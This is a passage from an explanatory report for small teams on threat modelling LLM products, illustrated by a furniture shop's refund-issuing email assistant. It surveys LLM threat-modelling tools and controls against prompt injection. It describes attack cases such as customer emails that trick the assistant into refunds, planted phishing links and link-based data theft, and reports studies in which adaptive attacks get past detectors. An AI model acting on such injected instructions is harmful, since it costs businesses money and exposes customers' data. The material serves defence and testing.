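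An expert can also help before the team starts, by spending half an hour on what the product most needs to protect. If money is short, this half hour may be the first thing to drop, because the novices who began with that question found 15 of the 17 known high-priority threats without any expert. The expert should also bring a checklist, since the four security experts who had a catalogue did much better than the five who did not.

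None of these experiments tested how best to divide an expert's time, and none involved a language model, so this order of work is an inference from where beginners made mistakes. It also assumes that the expert understands language models, which a team can check by asking a candidate how they would stop prompt injection. If the candidate suggests only a filter or better instructions, the team should keep looking, because that person believes prompt injection can be completely fixed.

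## Using a language model as the analyst

A team that cannot find or afford an expert can ask a language model to propose threats the team has not thought of and to judge whether a proposed threat is real. Models have become fairly good at proposing threats, including threats to products that contain a language model. Relying on their judgement is riskier, because a beginner who trusts the advice accepts the model's errors too.

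### From a description to a list of threats

STRIDE GPT is the simplest of the automated tools. Its developer, Matthew Adams of the bank Citi, told SE Radio that he wanted people outside security to find it easy. The user types a description of the product, uploads an architecture diagram or gives the address of a code repository. A model first turns a diagram or code into a written description. The tool then sends the description to a language model, which typically returns two or three threats for each STRIDE category. The user can also ask for controls, risk scores, and test cases that a developer can turn into code.

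STRIDE GPT relies on what its model learned about security in training. ThreMoLIA, which Jedrzejewski and colleagues designed for products built on language models, also retrieves relevant documents. It stores threat catalogues, design documents and earlier threat models as vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. For each request, it adds the closest passages to the prompt along with the data flow diagram. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a team add a new catalogue without retraining the model. The model proposes threats and controls, an automatic check gives the result a "health score", and people decide whether to accept it or refine the prompt. Jedrzejewski and colleagues warn that retrieving too much can obscure important details.

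*ASTRIDE* aims to automate the whole threat modelling process. Three fairly small models that can read images, each with extra training on annotated diagrams, list the threats they find in a diagram of an agent. A reasoning model from OpenAI then compares the three lists and writes the final one. The design has no step in which a person accepts or rejects a threat.

### How much the tools find

The first tests were encouraging but not very demanding. In *Facilitating Threat Modeling by Leveraging Large Language Models* (2024), Elsharef, Zeng and Gu gave Meta's Llama 2 twelve technical documents and asked six questions about each, such as how a design protects data in transit. Two raters found more than 75 per cent of the 72 answers satisfactory, and retrieval improved the answers. But many questions only required the model to find something in a document. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for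 threat modelling of cloud systems, criticised the study for lacking a comprehensive evaluation.

Comparisons with people's threat models gave worse results. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) collected 56 threat models from six tools for two applications with biometric login. These overlapped little with lists representing the work of novices and experts, and the overlap was lowest for expert-level threats. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling* (Batista, 2025) tested STRIDE GPT with three models and four kinds of prompt on a research institute's web application. No combination came close to the hand-made reference in all six STRIDE categories, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 produced more detailed threats than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro.

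Neither study covered a language model product. *Threat Modeling with LLMs*, a 2026 blog post, describes a summer 2025 test on one, a sample application that writes newsletters with generative AI. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researcher had noticed that models often invent details about a system when they have too little information about it. The post's alternative to STRIDE GPT therefore interviews the developer and drafts a list of attackers, entry points, assets and assumptions, which the developer corrects before the model looks for threats.

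| Set-up | Precision | Recall | Recall, AI-specific threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE GPT | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Interview only | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Model's own draft of the context | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Interview and draft | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Full method, with the developer's corrections | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The recall figures are all multiples of one seventh, or of one fifth for the AI-specific threats, so the reference list seems to have contained only seven threats, five of them AI-specific. If so, STRIDE GPT found three of the seven with its list of 21 or 22 threats, and the full method found six with its list of 13. Finding one more or one fewer would change recall by 14 percentage points, so the large differences in recall depend on only a few threats.

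The best evidence so far comes from Adamov and colleagues' test of ThreMoLIA on an insecure banking application with 63 known flaws. Using OpenAI's GPT-5 and only a diagram and a short description, the tool anticipated 46 of them, against 35 for Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool. With extra documentation, ThreMoLIA anticipated 54 in one configuration and 52 in another, and the two together covered 58. If the combined result is everything that either configuration found, the first found six flaws that the second missed, and the second found four that the first missed. This is a good reason for a small team to run a model more than once.

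In this test, the researchers evaluated their own tool and did not count irrelevant threats, so a longer list could only raise its score. GPT-5 might also have seen this public application in training, and the researchers could only rename it to reduce that risk. Still, finding 46 of 63 threats from a diagram is a lot for a tool that needs no security expert to run it. The result is also broadly in line with STRIDE GPT's performance on Google's shopping-agent protocol, where it at least partly matched about two thirds of the threats Aviv and colleagues had listed.

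*ASTRIDE* has much less evidence behind it. Its developers trained the image models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams and published training curves and a few examples. In one example, a model flagged only prompt injection before training, but also flagged corrupted context and unsafe tool use afterwards. The developers did not report precision or recall, or compare the models with people. They noted signs that the models had fitted their training data too closely.

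Newer models are not necessarily reliable. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (May 2026), Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy tested 52 configurations of eight models on sorting threats to 5G networks into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to rely on. However, finding threats matters more to a small team than sorting them, and some of the eight were small models that a team with access to the best hosted ones would have little reason to choose. GPT-5 was no longer OpenAI's newest model when Adamov and colleagues published, so their figures probably understate what a team could get now.

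### Judging threats with a model's advice

A team still has to decide which of the proposed threats are real. Mbaka and Tuma's pilot study of diagrams also tested whether a model helps with this. Some of the 41 students could question GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, in their own words.

| Material besides the written description | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Invented threats accepted (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 20) |
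|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and model | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with the model recognised about two more real threats, but they also accepted more invented ones. Without a diagram, these effects nearly cancelled out. With a diagram, the model made students less accurate overall, and they scored barely above the ten correct answers expected from guessing. The model seems mainly to have made students more willing to accept a threat as real, which raises recall without improving their judgement.

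In one of the invented threats, for example, an attacker with no account submits code to a GitHub repository to prepare a later attack. The threat sounds alarming and is described in the right vocabulary, but GitHub's branch protection rules, which restrict changes to the protected part of a repository, prevent it. To reject the threat, a student has to know about that setting or look for it.

All 21 students with access to the model took the first advice it gave them. Ten were complete novices in security and only two had hands-on experience, so they may have been an unusually weak group. Mbaka and Tuma suggest that this could explain some of the errors. The model is also very old, and a current one would probably give better advice. But better advice may help less than expected, because people have less reason to check a source that is usually right.

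Mbaka and Tuma planned to repeat the experiment with professionals from freelancing and survey platforms, but they do not appear to have published results from that phase. A later, larger experiment by Mbaka and colleagues did not test model advice.

A larger experiment on a related task found the same habit. *The impact of LLM-generated models on novice domain modelers* (2026) reports on 127 undergraduates who had to identify the main concepts in a software project and the relationships between them. Two groups started from a language model's draft and a third started from scratch. The drafts helped, particularly with relationships. On average, however, students kept 67 per cent of the incorrect concepts in the draft, compared with 85 per cent of the correct ones. A team that starts from a model's threat list could easily keep many of its errors too.

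Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues consider this kind of over-reliance itself a threat. They want threat models to show where flawed language model output could spread through a system and who is responsible for checking it. Flaws in a threat list written by a model can spread in this way, because the team uses the list to choose its controls.

### Shostack's doubts, and the reply

Shostack expects little from chatbots in this work for now. In the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, he points out that judging a threat model takes some skill in making one. Chatbots write confidently, which readers take as a sign of knowledge, and at such tedious length that readers stop paying attention.

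He saw this happen in his first course on threat modelling with AI, which he describes in *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI*. One student gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times and got 20 threats in one run and 44 in another. Some outputs ran to 50 pages or more, and nobody wanted to review them. A remark from the course suggests that an untrained team might accept such a list: "Before this course, I would have accepted this as a good threat model!"

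The varying length is a smaller problem than it may seem, since the student teams in the newspaper experiment varied far more, from 8 valid threats to 53. The number of pages is a bigger problem because, at the truck maker's pace of five minutes per threat, reviewing 44 threats would take more than three and a half hours. A team that stopped after ten would have reviewed only the ten that happened to be listed first.

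In May 2026, in *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, Shostack criticised a threat model that Anthropic's Claude had produced for a code sample. Its list of assets mixed things an attacker might want with ways to attack and possible consequences. He called it just credible enough to convince a non-expert, and hard to act on. He is probably right about the list, but the same answer also identified concrete flaws, including passwords written into the code and an SQL injection on a named page. Fixing those would make the product safer.

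The main reply to these doubts is that many small teams would otherwise do no threat modelling at all. Shostack grants this, and says that a model might improve security compared with no threat modelling or with untrained people doing it. Adams, for his part, thinks that most organisations cannot afford to threat model every system, because it takes so much expertise. Since unaided beginners often find only a quarter to a third of the applicable threats, even a mediocre list from a model could add something. (Both men have a stake in this. Adams built one of the tools, while Shostack sells courses on using AI for threat modelling and advises a company that makes software for it.)

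The case for using a model does not justify letting it do everything. The energy company Equinor tells its teams not to generate threat models with AI, because the value comes from people thinking through the system together. It recommends using AI afterwards to challenge the team's work, discuss attacks and explain unfamiliar terms. Shostack similarly argues in *How could LLMs change threat modeling* that much of the benefit comes from taking part, for example when someone notices that a design makes no sense, and that little of that ends up in the written record. A team that only reads a model's list would miss this benefit and would still need the skill to check the list. *AI And the TMM*, a presentation at an OWASP conference, describes this as a shift from needing expertise to do threat modelling to needing it to validate what the AI did.

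### What a match with a reference list leaves open

Most of the tests above compare a model's list with a list that people wrote. People miss threats, so a real threat that the model finds but they missed counts as an error. This could explain some of STRIDE GPT's very low precision in the newsletter test, which seems to have had seven reference threats. Adamov and colleagues counted known flaws instead, but an expert still has to decide whether a generated threat describes a given flaw, and a vague threat may seem to cover several.

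A list can also match the reference and still be of little use. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues found that models repeated common security knowledge. For a system with face recognition, ChatGPT warned of attackers who try many inputs and recommended limiting the number of attempts, as almost any security guide would. STRIDE GPT listed an instruction to log every login attempt as a threat, although it is a control. Verreydt and colleagues propose that a useful description is actionable (it pinpoints a design flaw and suggests what to do), explains why the threat matters, and fits the system in question. Models can write such descriptions. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker holds up a good photograph of the user to get past the face recognition, which gives a developer much more information than "the user can be spoofed".

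Even a good list of threats helps only if the team acts on the right ones. A tool that adds five real threats and fifteen false ones could leave a team worse off if the team spends its week on the false ones. *Threat Modeling with LLMs* gives a similar reason for not formally publishing its results: precision and recall do not show whether developers can produce an equally good threat model in less time.

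A proper test would randomly assign teams to work with or without a model, let them build their products, and then have outsiders attack the results. *Beyond Automation* (2026) shows that part of this is feasible in a related field. It paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). In each pair, one person, chosen at random, worked with a language model and the other without, for eight hours. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on threat modelling with a current model, let alone one that follows the products afterwards.

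### A routine for a small team

The evidence supports having the team list threats before the model does. The students who started from a draft kept most of its errors, and a team that has already thought about its product can compare the model's suggestions with its own. No experiment has tested the following routine as a whole.

1. The team works through the drawing and the notes beside the model, and writes down its own threats before anyone opens a chatbot.
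2. One person gives the model the drawing, the notes and a current catalogue, and asks it to state its assumptions about the product. The team corrects these before asking for any threats, because models tend to invent what they do not know.
3. The model proposes threats without seeing the team's list. In a new conversation, it then gets the list and suggests what is missing. Asking for at most ten threats, in one sentence each, keeps the output short enough to read.
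4. The team accepts a threat only if it names an element in the drawing, an attacker and a consequence.
5. For each threat that passes, somebody finds the code, setting or permission that would make it possible, or tries the attack on a test copy.

In the furniture shop, the model might suggest that "attackers may exploit prompt injection to compromise the system". The team would reject or rewrite this because it leaves out which element is attacked and who the attacker is, and "compromise" is vague. A usable version would be "anyone who places an order can write a delivery comment that makes the assistant issue a refund, which costs the shop money".

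The fourth step removes vague threats but not false ones. The invented GitHub threat named an attacker, an element and a consequence, but was still false. The fifth step would have caught it, because someone looking at the repository's settings would have found the rule that blocks the attack. Unlike the students, a small team can inspect its own code and settings. Asking the same model whether the threat is real is not a sufficient check.

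A team that does not want to share its design with an outside company could run a model on its own computers. In *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling*, Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise (2026) found that locally hosted models can find privacy threats about as well as remotely hosted ones. The researchers also got more accurate and complete results when several copies of a model simulated a group discussion. A simulated discussion may be the closest substitute a founder working alone has for a colleague who disagrees.

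## Choosing controls that hold when the model is fooled

After listing the valid threats, a team has to choose controls for them. SQL injection has an established fix, although David C recalls that attacks peaked only around 2010 and that safe defaults came after a decade of breaches. Prompt injection has no comparable fix, and a small application team cannot retrain the model to resist it better.

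According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 advice is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. For each threat on its list, a team can ask what would happen if the model did exactly what the attacker wanted. In the furniture shop, the tool runner would pay out any amount on any order, which the team can change without making the model any harder to fool.

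### Six controls for the furniture shop

Suppose the shop receives 200 emails a day. Ten lead to refunds, eight of which are under 100 euros and total about 360 euros. The team might choose the following controls.

| Control | In the furniture shop | Cost to customers | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a capability | The model picks refund reasons from a fixed list and no longer receives delivery comments | None they would notice | Almost none |
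| Narrow permissions | Lookups and refunds work only on the orders of the customer who has logged in | Logging in through a link before asking about an order | Part of the login code |
| Ask a person | Refunds of 100 euros or more wait for an employee | Two customers a day wait a few hours | Perhaps ten minutes a day |
| Check in ordinary code | The tool runner refuses refunds that break the shop's rules, and stops automatic refunds at 500 euros a day | On a busy day, some small refunds wait too | An edit whenever the refund terms change |
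| Filter inputs | A detector screens every email | A few honest emails a day get stuck | New tests when the detector or the product changes |
| Log and alert | An employee gets a message about every refused refund, and when the day's total passes 400 euros | None | Somebody has to read the messages |

The controls near the top depend least on how the attacker words the attack. Nobody can misuse a capability that the team has deleted, whereas a filter has to recognise the attack, and a log prevents nothing by itself. Approval is the exception to this order, since it is weaker than checks in code but comes before them. The team has to decide which actions need a person's approval before it can write code to enforce that.

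### Taking power away from the model

Removing data and abilities the assistant doesn't need is the control that takes the least effort. The assistant doesn't need to explain refunds in its own words, and a fixed list of reasons closes the route by which one email could influence later conversations. It doesn't need delivery comments either, since only the driver uses them.

David C passes on a rule for narrowing permissions from a discussion between Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant answering a customer should therefore be able to see and do only what that customer could see and do on the website. A forged sender address would defeat this, so the shop needs the login link. The tool runner must also check the customer's rights on every request. OpenAI's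 *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states more generally that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions someone has authorised.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) measured the effect of narrowing an agent's permissions on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday tasks while reading text that contains attacks. With GPT-4o mini on banking and workplace chat tasks, attacks succeeded in 46–49 per cent of cases when the agent could call every function, and in 6–7 per cent when it could call only those its task needed. A support assistant has to be ready for any request, whereas benchmark tasks are known beforehand, so its permissions will be somewhat wider than the task in hand requires.

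*INFUSE* (2026) found much less benefit from two controls of this kind when it tested them on agents that type commands into a computer's shell. Neither clearly reduced attacks, and one of them, Progent, cut the rate of useful work by 64–75 per cent on three of four models. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Progent reduced normal task completion by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo, where tools are narrower. The difference is probably because a shell can do almost anything, which makes it hard to restrict without breaking it, while a tool that only looks up a customer's order is easy to restrict. For a small team, *INFUSE* is more a reason to avoid general-purpose tools than to give up on permissions.

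### Asking a person

Human approval gives less protection the more times an attacker can try. If an employee spots 90 per cent of bad refund requests and an attacker can trigger 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated an attacker in full control of a model, with a human reviewer as the only barrier. Reviewers who tired under the load let a severe action through in every episode, and even a reviewer who never tired did so in 93 per cent of episodes. When the software allowed one approval request per episode and automatically refused the rest, tiring reviewers let a severe action through in only 17 per cent of episodes. The simulation assumed how reviewers would behave, so the exact figures mean little, but a limit on requests takes only a few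 lines of code.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, also warn that attackers can make a harmful action look harmless to the person approving it. The shop's approval screen should therefore take the price, delivery date and earlier refunds from the order database, so that the only part an attacker may have written is the model's explanation of why the customer deserves the money.

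An employee can handle two requests a day. Sending all ten refunds for approval would add little safety on the small ones, and the employee would soon start approving by habit.

### Checking in ordinary code

Before entering a refund, the tool runner can check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that it arrived within the return period, that nobody has refunded it already and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. Then it adds the refund to the day's total and compares that with the cap. It has to compare the total and enter the refund in a single database transaction. Otherwise two requests that arrive together could both pass when the total is 450 euros.

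Replies also need checks. The assistant's code can send them as plain text and remove any link that leads outside the shop's own site, since a link can carry stolen data to whoever controls the address.

Aljumaily and colleagues tested such checks on two real models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In each of the 13 tasks, something the model read contained an attacker's instruction. Each cell in the table gives the smaller model's figure first.

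| Defence | Attacks carried out | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66%, 86% | 50%, 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65%, 55% | 59%, 100% |
| Warning, and marks around outside text | 42%, 40% | 54%, 100% |
| Marks, and a detector | 10%, 0% | 37%, 100% |
| List of allowed tools, checked in code | 42%, 67% | 78%, 99% |
| Basic checks on each tool request | 10%, 21% | 73%, 100% |
| Strict checks tied to the user's task | 1%, 8% | 71%, 99% |

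With the strict checks in place, the models still requested the attacker's action in 64 and 84 per cent of cases, but the code refused nearly all of those requests. The attacks that still succeeded all came from one of the 13 tasks, in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write. Code can check who receives a refund and how much, but it can't easily detect that a polite, well-formed reply is untrue, so human review is most useful for that kind of content.

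The smaller model completed more normal tasks with strict checks than with no defence. Without the checks, it often took unauthorised actions by mistake even when there was no attacker, and the checks blocked those too.

The protection depends heavily on how carefully a team writes the checks. Aljumaily and colleagues took 33 working variations of their attacks, many of which were the same request written differently. A list of allowed tools would have admitted 27 of them, basic checks 18, more careful checks 6 and strict checks 1. The furniture shop can avoid much of this problem by having the model pass only an order number and an amount, and rejecting anything that isn't a plain number.

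On the larger model, the detector beat the strict checks. No attacks succeeded against the detector, while 8 per cent succeeded against the strict checks. But attackers don't always use the same wording, so this result is not a good argument for putting filters first.

### Filters and the 95 per cent problem

If a vendor's filter stops 95 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one past it. After 90 attempts the chance is 99 per cent. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls 95 per cent "very much a failing grade" in web security.

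This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same 5 per cent chance of success. A filter that always gives the same text the same score will stop every copy of an email if it stops the first, so sending identical copies does not improve the attacker's chances. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, does better than the formula predicts.

Average success rates can also mislead. In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the best kind of attack on the smaller model got past the marks and detector 21 per cent of the time. Ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 91 per cent chance of at least one success, but the researchers' estimate was only 38 per cent, because some tasks were much easier to attack than others.

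OWASP also recommends quotas, which reduce the number of attempts. If the shop answered only five emails a day from each customer account, an attacker with one account would have a 23 per cent chance of getting at least one email past the filter in a day (1 − 0.95^5). Opening more accounts would raise that chance.

The refund cap would limit automatic refunds to 500 euros a day however many attacks succeeded. This assumes that the team's code is correct and that the refund tool is the only way the model can move money. An attacker who uses up the day's total also leaves honest customers waiting for an employee.

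The 95 per cent detection rate may not carry over to the team's product. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the text that agents read. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95 per cent of the attacks in a benchmark that resembled its training data, but only 2 per cent of those in AgentDojo, when set to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless texts.

Some detectors did far worse on harmless text at their default settings. PIGuard gave its maximum score to the message "Password updated", and it would have blocked 60 per cent of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. The best detector, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo and every attack in a simulated customer service benchmark. It would have blocked under 2 per cent of that benchmark's harmless tasks, which for the furniture shop would mean blocking about three emails a day.

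Those attacks were all fixed in advance. Ma and colleagues had a language model rewrite the attacks over six rounds, using only whether each one had worked. When PIGuard protected an agent running on GPT-4o mini, it stopped every fixed attack, but 28 per cent of the rewritten ones succeeded. PIGuard and another filter also cut completion of normal tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. Progent, which restricts tools, held the success rate of the rewritten attacks to about 8 per cent.

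Filters are still worth having if false alarms are rare. In Aljumaily and colleagues' test, adding the marks and detector to the strict checks stopped the remaining attacks, but the share of normal tasks the smaller model completed fell from 71 to 44 per cent. A small team can follow Liu's advice and measure false alarms on its own data before paying for a filter. The furniture shop could run last month's emails through a free detector and count how many it would have blocked. David C advises against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword the attack, and against any product that claims to stop prompt injection entirely.

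### Logging and alerting

An attacker usually has to refine an attack, so refused tool requests can be an early warning, as David C points out. The furniture shop's tool runner should rarely refuse anything in normal use, so ten refusals in an hour from one account are worth investigating.

Checking the logs regularly also limits how long a successful attack can go on. The shop can lose at most the daily cap multiplied by the number of days until somebody notices. With a cap of 500 euros, that is up to 3,500 euros if the team checks once a week, which is a good reason for a small team to check every morning. The log must contain the tool requests and refusals as well as the conversations.

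### Short rules for agents

Some practitioners have condensed all this into rules that a team can apply in minutes.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak the data, so a team should remove at least one. Willison lists many products in which researchers had demonstrated such leaks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and reports that vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the way to send data out. These fixes show that removing one of the three stops a known attack, but they don't show how often attackers exploit products that keep all three. The rule also covers only data theft, so it doesn't help prevent fraudulent refunds.

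Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three requires a person's approval or another reliable check. The furniture shop's assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' emails, sees orders and issues refunds.

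In the newsletter *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's rule as the best practical advice available. The newsletter also describes how 14 researchers bypassed 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90 per cent. Willison then added an objection that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data, yet Meta's diagram labels that combination safe. For example, an assistant that could edit help articles but not see orders could still publish false refund terms. Meta says that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that people may confirm a warning without reading it.

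No published experiment seems to have compared products that follow either rule with products that don't. The rules are mainly useful because they help a small team quickly spot the dangerous combination, which it could miss while working through 69 pairs one by one.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter principle, that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that achieve this to different degrees. One of their examples is a customer service chatbot for a furniture retailer, for which they recommend two designs.

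In the action-selector design, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. For the furniture shop's assistant, the model would turn an email into "order status" or "refund request" plus an order number. Ordinary code would then carry out the action and fill in a prepared reply. Context minimisation lets the model write the reply, but the software first deletes the customer's message from the prompt, so instructions in the email cannot shape the answer.

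These controls make the product less flexible. A customer who asks something the team did not foresee gets no useful answer, and replies written without access to the customer's message may miss its point. A team could send those cases to an employee, which a five-person company would probably want to do anyway.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argued from ten worked examples and did not test the designs against attacks or measure lost usefulness. The closest measurements are of CaMeL, which uses another of the six designs. In this design, the model writes a program from the user's request before anything reads outside text, and the program then runs as written. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it caused the largest drop in normal task completion on four of the five models they tested.

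CaMeL relies on the user's request being honest, but in a support assistant the customer may be the attacker. That favours the action-selector design for the furniture shop. A result from Ma and colleagues supports this indirectly, because a fixed list of actions stops the choice of action from depending on outside text. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 88 per cent of the time when the user left that choice to outside text, such as a to-do list, compared with 64 and 43 per cent for two more precise kinds of request.

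### Recording what remains

After all six controls, a customer may still talk the assistant into a small refund that the rules allow but an employee would have refused. A strict reading of Meta's rule would require a person to approve every refund, although the shop could argue that its code is the other reliable check. Either way the team has chosen to live with a risk, and it should write that down:

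1. Threat: a customer's email makes the assistant refund an order that does not deserve it.
2. What limits it: the login, the refund rules, the 100-euro limit and the daily cap.
3. Worst case: 500 euros a day, and 1,500 over a long weekend when nobody reads the alerts.
4. Who accepted it: one named person, with the date.
5. When to look again: after a confirmed case, a higher cap, a new tool or a new model.

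The third line is the most useful because it makes the team put a number on the worst case. If nobody can estimate that number, or nobody is willing to sign off on it, the control is too weak or the feature should be dropped. David C similarly argues that if a whole product cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use of a language model.

Some risks have no control listed beside them because only the provider can reduce them. The main one is how readily the model follows injected instructions. With no defence, Ma and colleagues' fixed attacks succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and, for every kind of request, at least 43 per cent of the time on GPT-4o mini. In *INFUSE*, training the model to resist such instructions was the only added defence that measurably helped. A small team can benefit from this training by choosing its model carefully, but it should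 not loosen the refund cap, because an attacker who adapts may succeed more often than these fixed attacks did.

Models can also memorise personal information from their training data and later repeat it, as Moia and colleagues note. The shop can't remove such information from the model or prevent a break-in on the provider's computers, but it can send less data, for instance by replacing customers' addresses with order numbers before the prompt leaves the server. The record for these risks should name the provider and list the data the shop sends it, so the team knows which customers to warn if the provider reports a breach.

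## Checking whether the threat model was right

The furniture shop's team has accepted a worst-case loss of 500 euros a day. That figure is right only if the refund cap works as intended, and it covers only the threats the team thought of. To answer Shostack's fourth question, whether they did a good job, the team has to test its controls against the threats on its list and then estimate how many threats it missed.

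### Turning a threat into a test

To test a threat, the team has to specify the state of the product when the attack arrives, the channel that carries the attacker's text, the attacker's goal, and the condition for passing. The table does this for three of the furniture shop's threats.

| Threat | State | Channel | Attacker's goal | The product passes if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer talks the assistant into a refund that the rules forbid | The customer has logged in and has one order, delivered 90 days ago | Email | A refund for that order | The order database shows no new refund |
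| A customer obtains someone else's address | The customer has logged in, and the test database holds another customer's order with an invented address | Email | The invented address | The address appears in no reply and no prompt |
| Someone with a stolen employee password plants a malicious link | A customer asks about returns, and the search finds the altered article | Help article | A reply containing the link | The reply has no link that leads outside the shop's site |

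The first condition for passing is about the order database because the model may tell a customer it has issued a refund even though the tool runner refused the request.

A team cannot test a vague threat, because it doesn't know what the attacker wants or where to look for the result. Many threats generated by tools are this vague. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka (2024), in *I'm Getting Information that I Can Act on Now*, showed 15 people, mostly software engineers and security experts, the reports that two popular tools had produced for an online vaccination record. Some entries gave no more detail than "A generic tampering threat". The participants mainly wanted detail about each threat and its remedy, but the reports did not contain enough for them to make decisions with confidence.

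Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, use almost the same four parts in what they call a threat snapshot: the agent's state (including the full text the model would receive at that moment), the attacker's objective, a rule for inserting the attack into that text, and a rule for scoring the output from 0 to 1. For example, a travel planner has fetched several web pages and is writing a seven-day itinerary for Armenia. One of those pages contains the attack, the objective is to get a phishing link into the itinerary, and the score depends on how much of the link appears there.

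A snapshot can start in the middle of a conversation because a model keeps no memory between calls. Its only information about the conversation is the text it receives, so a tester can write that text directly instead of playing through the earlier steps.

Attacks with several steps need several snapshots. In one example, a research agent reads the web and writes reports for a trading agent that can buy shares. One snapshot tests whether a web page can get a chosen text into the report, and another tests whether a report can make the trading agent buy. Bazinska and colleagues score the whole attack with the lower of the two scores, which they call a lower bound on the risk because other routes may exist. For this route, though, it is more like an upper bound, because if each step works half the time, independently of the other, the route works only a quarter of the time.

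Threat snapshots test only the model, but the furniture shop's most important controls are in its own code. The team can test that code by replacing the model with a short script that always requests what an attacker would want: a refund on a stranger's order, a refund of 5,000 euros, a second refund on the same order, or two simultaneous refunds when the day's total is 450 euros. Ordinary code gives the same answer every time, so one run per rule is usually enough. The simultaneous refunds need more runs because their timing varies.

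Repeated tests with the real model matter most where little else protects the customer, for example against a false statement in a polite reply. They are also useful for refunds if the team records both how often the model requests a forbidden refund and how often the refund goes through. A rise in these requests is a warning even if no refund goes through.

### Ten agents, 947 attackers

Bazinska and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Lakera, wrote snapshots for ten invented agents, including the travel planner and a shopping assistant. Each agent had three levels of defence: brief instructions, more elaborate instructions, and brief instructions plus a check in which the same model judged the output. They then ran a game in which 947 people attacked the agents and saw a score after each attempt. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, and about one in 18 succeeded.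 The researchers kept the 210 strongest and used them on 34 models, repeating each test five times.

Most models resisted attacks better when they wrote out intermediate reasoning steps before answering, but two very small models got worse. Larger models were safer than smaller ones from the same family only when reasoning was on, and then only modestly. Models available only as a service mostly did better than downloadable models, though the comparison is not quite fair because the services often include extra filters.

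More capable models tended to be safer, but the two most capable ranked only eighth and fourteenth for safety. The ranking also changed with the type of attack, so a model that is good at keeping its instructions secret may be worse at refusing a forbidden tool request. The study did not measure how well the models did their normal work. The models date from 2025, so a small team will learn more from copying the method than from the ranking.

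Attack quality made a large difference. The attacks the researchers published averaged 0.18 across the models, while the 210 they had selected averaged 0.56. Selecting the best attacks guaranteed a gap, but real attackers also keep what works. A developer who writes 60 attack emails in an afternoon will probably produce attacks closer in quality to the set that averaged 0.18.

### What 60 clean tries show

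If the team sends those 60 emails and none succeeds, the true attack success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 4.9 per cent. The team can therefore put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 5 per cent on the rate, because with any higher rate it would have seen at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time. For n tries with no successes, the upper bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

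As with the 95 per cent filter, holding attacks to a 5 per cent success rate gives little protection against repeated tries. The last column of the table assumes the true rate is at the upper bound.

| Clean tries | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an attacker with 20 tries succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
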